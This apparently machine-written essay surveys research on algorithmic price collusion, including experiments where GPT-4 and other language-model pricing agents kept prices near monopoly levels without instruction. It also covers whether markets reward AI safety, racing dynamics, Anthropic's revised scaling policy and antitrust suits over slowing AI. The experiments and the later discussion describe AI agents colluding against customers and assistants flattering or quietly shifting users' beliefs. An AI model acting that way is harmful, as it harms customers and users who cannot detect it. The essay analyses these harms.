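Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the study inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the study used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to estimate the effect.

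In an earlier working paper on the same data, Assad and co-authors reported that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where stations had local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. Better demand forecasts should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. But the researchers couldn't observe the programs, and couldn't tell from prices whether the programs had learned to retaliate or charged high prices for another reason.

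### Language models that set prices

Language models learn something about business from their training data, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two sellers a GPT-4 agent and ran the market for 300 periods. The agents could see up to 100 periods of prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. They could communicate only through prices, and their instructions didn't suggest cooperating with a rival.

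The researchers compared two prompts that told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. Profits were close to a monopoly's with the first prompt, and the average price with the second was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

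To test whether fear of a price war mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The agents retaliated only mildly. With the first prompt, when a rival's price fell by 0.10, the agent's next price fell by only about 0.01. The agents may therefore have kept prices high because they expected much stronger retaliation than their rivals would have carried out.

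Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the average price, although the Q-learning programs had become more competitive when they gave less weight to future profits. Prompting a model to favor earlier profits may therefore be a poor substitute for training it to do so. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79 and the agents' profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

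The size of the effect varies between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the average price with the second prompt was below the competitive level. Charging the agents simulated damages or adding another active seller reduced high prices more than warning the agents in the prompt did.

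Competing firms may also use models from different providers, and these models can coordinate to some extent without having trained together. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put small models from four providers in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, Gemini 72%, and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixed markets were no less collusive on average than single-model markets, although the market with one seller from each provider was less collusive than the single-model average. Gemini tended to lead prices up, but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less.

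### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that high prices can arise even if neither seller retaliates. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, the kind that leads to a stable mixture of models in Farina and Perdomo's theory. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never responds to its rival.

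Suppose that costs are zero, customers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The second seller can set its price at random, so that it is at least p with probability 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 to 1. The first seller then earns about 0.37 on average at any price in that range, because a lower price wins more sales but earns less on each. A slight change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. When the first seller charges that price, the second is cheaper 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37 on average. Customers therefore pay about 74% of the monopoly price, although the first seller has only learned the best reply to a rival whose prices are often high.

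In the same basic market, prices become competitive if both sellers use common kinds of no-regret algorithm. Hartline (2026) therefore argues in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that the high prices aren't collusion, because only one seller is behaving uncompetitively. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "collusion" more broadly, for any prices above the competitive level.

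### What regulators can detect

Regulators can test for uncompetitive pricing without settling that argument. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit of the data that a seller's algorithm collects. For each price the seller has charged, the audit checks whether a different price would have earned more on the same occasions. The seller fails if this is often the case. Many of the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained would probably fail, whether or not their price cuts count as punishment, because each could have earned more immediately by charging less.

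The original method required sellers to try every price from time to time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement by assuming the worst result compatible with the data. Regulators would still need to audit every seller, because in the example without threats, the seller that only learns could pass the audit. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests legal protection for algorithms that pass such tests and closer scrutiny of vendors that supply several competitors.

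### Coordination on influence

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI systems learn to coordinate on engagement, flattery or tone. Even *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), which discusses social media and streaming, is about prices.

The closest parallel comes from advertising. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning to set their prices and their bids for a prominent advertising position. When searching took shoppers a lot of effort, the programs learned to bid less for the position, which lowered the sellers' costs and brought prices below the competitive level. Data from Amazon fit the prediction, though the researchers had to infer which sellers used algorithms. Coordination can therefore help customers when it reduces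 wasteful bidding for their attention.

In the running example with five providers, coordination can harm or help, depending on k, the reward for being pushier than rivals. A provider's payoff is what it gains from use and from outdoing its rivals, minus what it loses from inaccurate predictions.

| k | Lean if independent | Lean if coordinated | Payoff if independent | Payoff if coordinated | Payoff in the period when one provider breaks ranks |
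|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.90 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

Coordination brings the lean to a monopoly's level, raising it when k is zero and lowering it when k is 1.2. In both cases, a provider that stops coordinating gains as much in that period as it loses in each later period of independent competition. Two periods of retaliation would therefore be enough to deter it, if it cares almost as much about the future as about the present.

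Providers would find it harder than sellers do to learn to coordinate, because a price is a single public number, while a change in a rival's tone takes many conversations to detect. Model releases are also infrequent. Even at one a week, 850,000 periods would take over 16,000 years. Coordination seems more plausible if providers use language models to decide which version to release or how friendly to make it, since these models may already predict that rivals would retaliate. Agents could also divide up a market instead of matching one another's behaviour. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to sell, and they split the market between them. If providers divided users in this way, each would have the same reason as a monopoly to steer its own users.

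A/B tests work against both kinds of coordination because they measure a provider's immediate gain from deviating and usually end before rivals can respond. When k is zero, they favour a less pushy model, which protects users. When k is 1.2, they favour a more flattering one, so joint restraint would last only if managers overruled the tests. An audit like Hartline's would flag providers in both cases, because each could gain immediately by changing its model. A regulator would also have to measure the effect on users to tell harmful coordination from helpful restraint.

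## Whether the market rewards safety

If users rewarded each provider for not influencing them, providers wouldn't need an agreement to hold back. But users can only reward what they notice. They can tell whether an assistant displays advertisements, read what its provider promises about their data, and sometimes notice flattery. They rarely notice that an assistant has gradually changed their beliefs. They also have little reason to choose an assistant based on how it harms other people. For example, if an assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel, the other person may never get an apology.

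Some illustrative numbers show why competition affects these harms differently. Suppose a provider could remove a harmful trait from its model at a cost of 2 per user.

| Harm from the trait | What users would pay, on average, to avoid it | Provider's gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to each user, and everyone notices | 5 | 3 |
| 5 to each user, and 22% notice | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 10 per user to other people, none to users | 0 | −2 |

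In all three cases, removing the trait does more good than it costs. In the first case, a provider that removes the trait can take users from its rivals. In the other two, it would have to charge more than its rivals or earn less. A monopolist could absorb that cost more easily, but nothing would force it to. In the second case, a specialist could still profit by serving only the 22% (the share of people who noticed any bias in the persuasive chatbot that Salvi and colleagues tested), but everyone else would keep the harmful assistant.

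### Advertising and privacy

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and on Go, a plan costing $8 a month. More expensive plans would have no ads, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). CMOtech reported that OpenAI also promised to always offer a version without ads and said it didn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them.

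Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out advertisements beside conversations with Claude and answers that advertisers have influenced. In its example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would reward a provider for getting people to stay longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short.

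In the running example, advertising raises c, the provider's gain from each unit of use, and therefore increases the provider's lean. With subscriptions, c stays above zero because frequent users are probably more likely to renew, but a flat fee gives the provider less reason to prolong a conversation. Anthropic has promised to explain its reasons if it reconsiders its policy, but hasn't promised to keep the policy forever.

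People who dislike advertisements can pay OpenAI to remove them or switch to a rival that has none, which is roughly what one would expect in a market where buyers can see a drawback. People are less able to choose a provider based on privacy, because they can compare companies' promises but can't check whether the companies keep them.

OpenAI's promise about time spent also does not rule out selecting models based on return visits, as in the A/B test of April 2025, since a company can do that without measuring how long users stay.

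Early results don't settle how much users mind advertisements in ChatGPT. A March 2026 update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people seldom dismissed the advertisements. The update gave no figures, and people may leave an advertisement open because they find it useful, because they don't mind it or because they haven't noticed its effect on them. By May, OpenAI was planning to extend the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Its *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* describes plans for businesses to reach people in "more native ways". If that makes advertising harder to tell apart from ordinary conversation, fewer users will be able to choose a provider by how it advertises.

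No one appears to have published an estimate of how many people switched assistants because of advertising or flattery. Egan and colleagues' card data show when customers switched but not why. The clearest sign of users leaving over a provider's conduct in 2026 is still the spike in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense. The agreement did not change the answers those users received, so people do sometimes act on concerns beyond their own interests.

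### A race between careful and careless teams

When buyers can't judge safety but can see which model is ahead, rivals have a reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety they would give up in a model where n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

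A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount t gains t/µ in its chance of winning. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win, so this gains the team t × se/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster when it wins, t/n. The two are equal at

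s = µ/(en),

and the teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. When capability matters a great deal (a high µ), cutting corners gains little. When there are many teams, each is unlikely to win anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks.

The formulas for better-informed teams give the following chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
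|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins a race among five.

More knowledge also makes the race more dangerous in this table. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is less careful when it sees a rival close behind. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. With five uninformed teams and µ = 2, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

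The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI providers release new models repeatedly and can lose users after a bad one, so it probably overstates the danger for chatbots. But it also assumes that a team suffers as much as anyone from a disaster it causes. A provider whose model harms only other people has even less reason to be careful than the teams in the model. The finding about information applies only to information about capability, so it doesn't count against publishing safety tests, which could help users reward careful providers.

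### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic followed the same logic in February 2026 when it dropped a safety commitment, though the commitment concerned catastrophes such as biological attacks, not influence on users. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

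Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

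Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor with poor safeguards is close behind. That is also when the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model would cut its own safety precautions.

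Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. However, rivals and customers can rely less on a freedom to pause than on a commitment to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its word, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth much.

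The same history offers some support for the hope that companies will compete to be safer, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In its review of the old policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic could add its own safeguards at a reasonable cost. But it expects that stronger ones may be impossible without collective action, and says its tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous enough to need them.

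So safeguards spread between rivals when adopting them took little sacrifice, while the commitment that could have forced a company to stop did not last. The spread of safeguards is only weak evidence that buyers reward safety. Companies may have copied Anthropic to satisfy customers, but they may also have wanted to prepare for regulation or keep their researchers happy, and Anthropic's review doesn't separate these motives.

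### Why a newcomer can be less careful

Safety can also make an established provider lose its lead. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and a newcomer that each train a model on their own data. Every input has one ideal answer for performance and another for safety. Each firm labels a fraction α of its training examples with the performance answer and the rest with the safety answer.

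A firm suffers reputational damage if its model strays too far from the safe answers. The incumbent's model can stray less before this happens, because regulators and the public watch large companies more closely. Users choose whichever model performs better.

Write L for the average squared gap between the two ideal answers. With unlimited data, the incumbent's model gives a weighted average of them, and its performance loss is

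(1 − α)² × L.

This loss comes from the safety requirement, so more data can't reduce it. A newcomer with no such requirement can set α to 1. Its loss then falls roughly as N^(−0.34), where N is its number of examples. Other researchers estimated the 0.34 for language models. A newcomer with a large enough finite dataset can therefore outperform an incumbent with unlimited data.

For example, suppose L is 1 and the incumbent has to use safe answers for 20% of its examples, which gives it a loss of 0.04. If it needed them for only 10%, its loss would be 0.01, and the newcomer would need about 59 times as much data to match it as in the 20% case. A strict requirement on the incumbent thus weakens the protection it gets from its data.

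The newcomer can still enter the market with a safety limit of its own if that limit is looser than the incumbent's. But the data it needs grow quickly as the two limits converge. With the same exponent, halving the performance advantage that the looser limit allows multiplies the data needed by about 8, or by about 15 once the advantage is small enough.

Regulators who watch only the largest firms therefore make it easier for new firms to enter, but those firms enter by being less safe, which Jagadeesan and colleagues call a race to the bottom for safety. The size of the problem depends on how much safety and performance conflict. If users dislike a harmful trait, removing it makes the product better in their view, so a newcomer gains little by keeping it. But if users enjoy flattery, a small companion app could supply it more freely than ChatGPT could and win the users who want it.

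The model covers only the newcomer's entry, not whether it survives. If the app grew, it would presumably face the same scrutiny as the incumbent.

### Pressure from the courts

Some of that scrutiny now comes from lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families have since filed similar suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025.

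Lawsuits can make a harm expensive for a provider even if no user leaves because of it. In the example at the start of this section, removing the trait that only 22% of users notice would be worthwhile if the expected penalty were more than 0.9 per user, and removing the trait that harms only other people would be worthwhile if it were more than 2. But a plaintiff usually has to identify an injury and connect it to the product. That is hard after a suicide, and much harder when an assistant has slightly changed the beliefs of millions of people.

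### Why agreeing to hold back is legally awkward

If buyers won't pay for restraint, providers could agree to hold back together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long hoped to get companies to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he concluded that this was no longer enough and called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He published the essay on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

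Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

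US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors about quality as well as price, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low bids would endanger the public. The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives publicly endorsing an essay may not amount to one.

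The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but not to a company slowing down alone. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. If that pressure is real, the plaintiffs would allow companies to restrain themselves only by acting alone, which would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

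An agreement to limit flattery would raise the same difficulty. In the running example, coordination makes providers less pushy if users strongly reward pushiness, but more pushy if they don't. A court would have to decide which kind of market it was dealing with, and subscribers who enjoy flattery could complain that the agreement had made their assistant worse.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

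Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may have the most to gain if everyone slows down together. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that independent monitors of AI companies would lack the power of banking regulators, who can rely on serious government penalties.

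Any agreement to slow down would also need a limit that companies could measure. They could, for example, publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree not to go below a certain level. But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and a limit on it could push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing such figures can make a race more dangerous because rivals learn how close they are. But an agreement still requires these figures, since nobody can enforce a limit without knowing who has reached it.

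More reinforcement learning could also lead to more flattery, because companies use it partly to make models produce answers that people rate highly. A limit on perplexity would not restrict this use, and companies that could no longer compete on predicting text might put more effort into pleasing their users.
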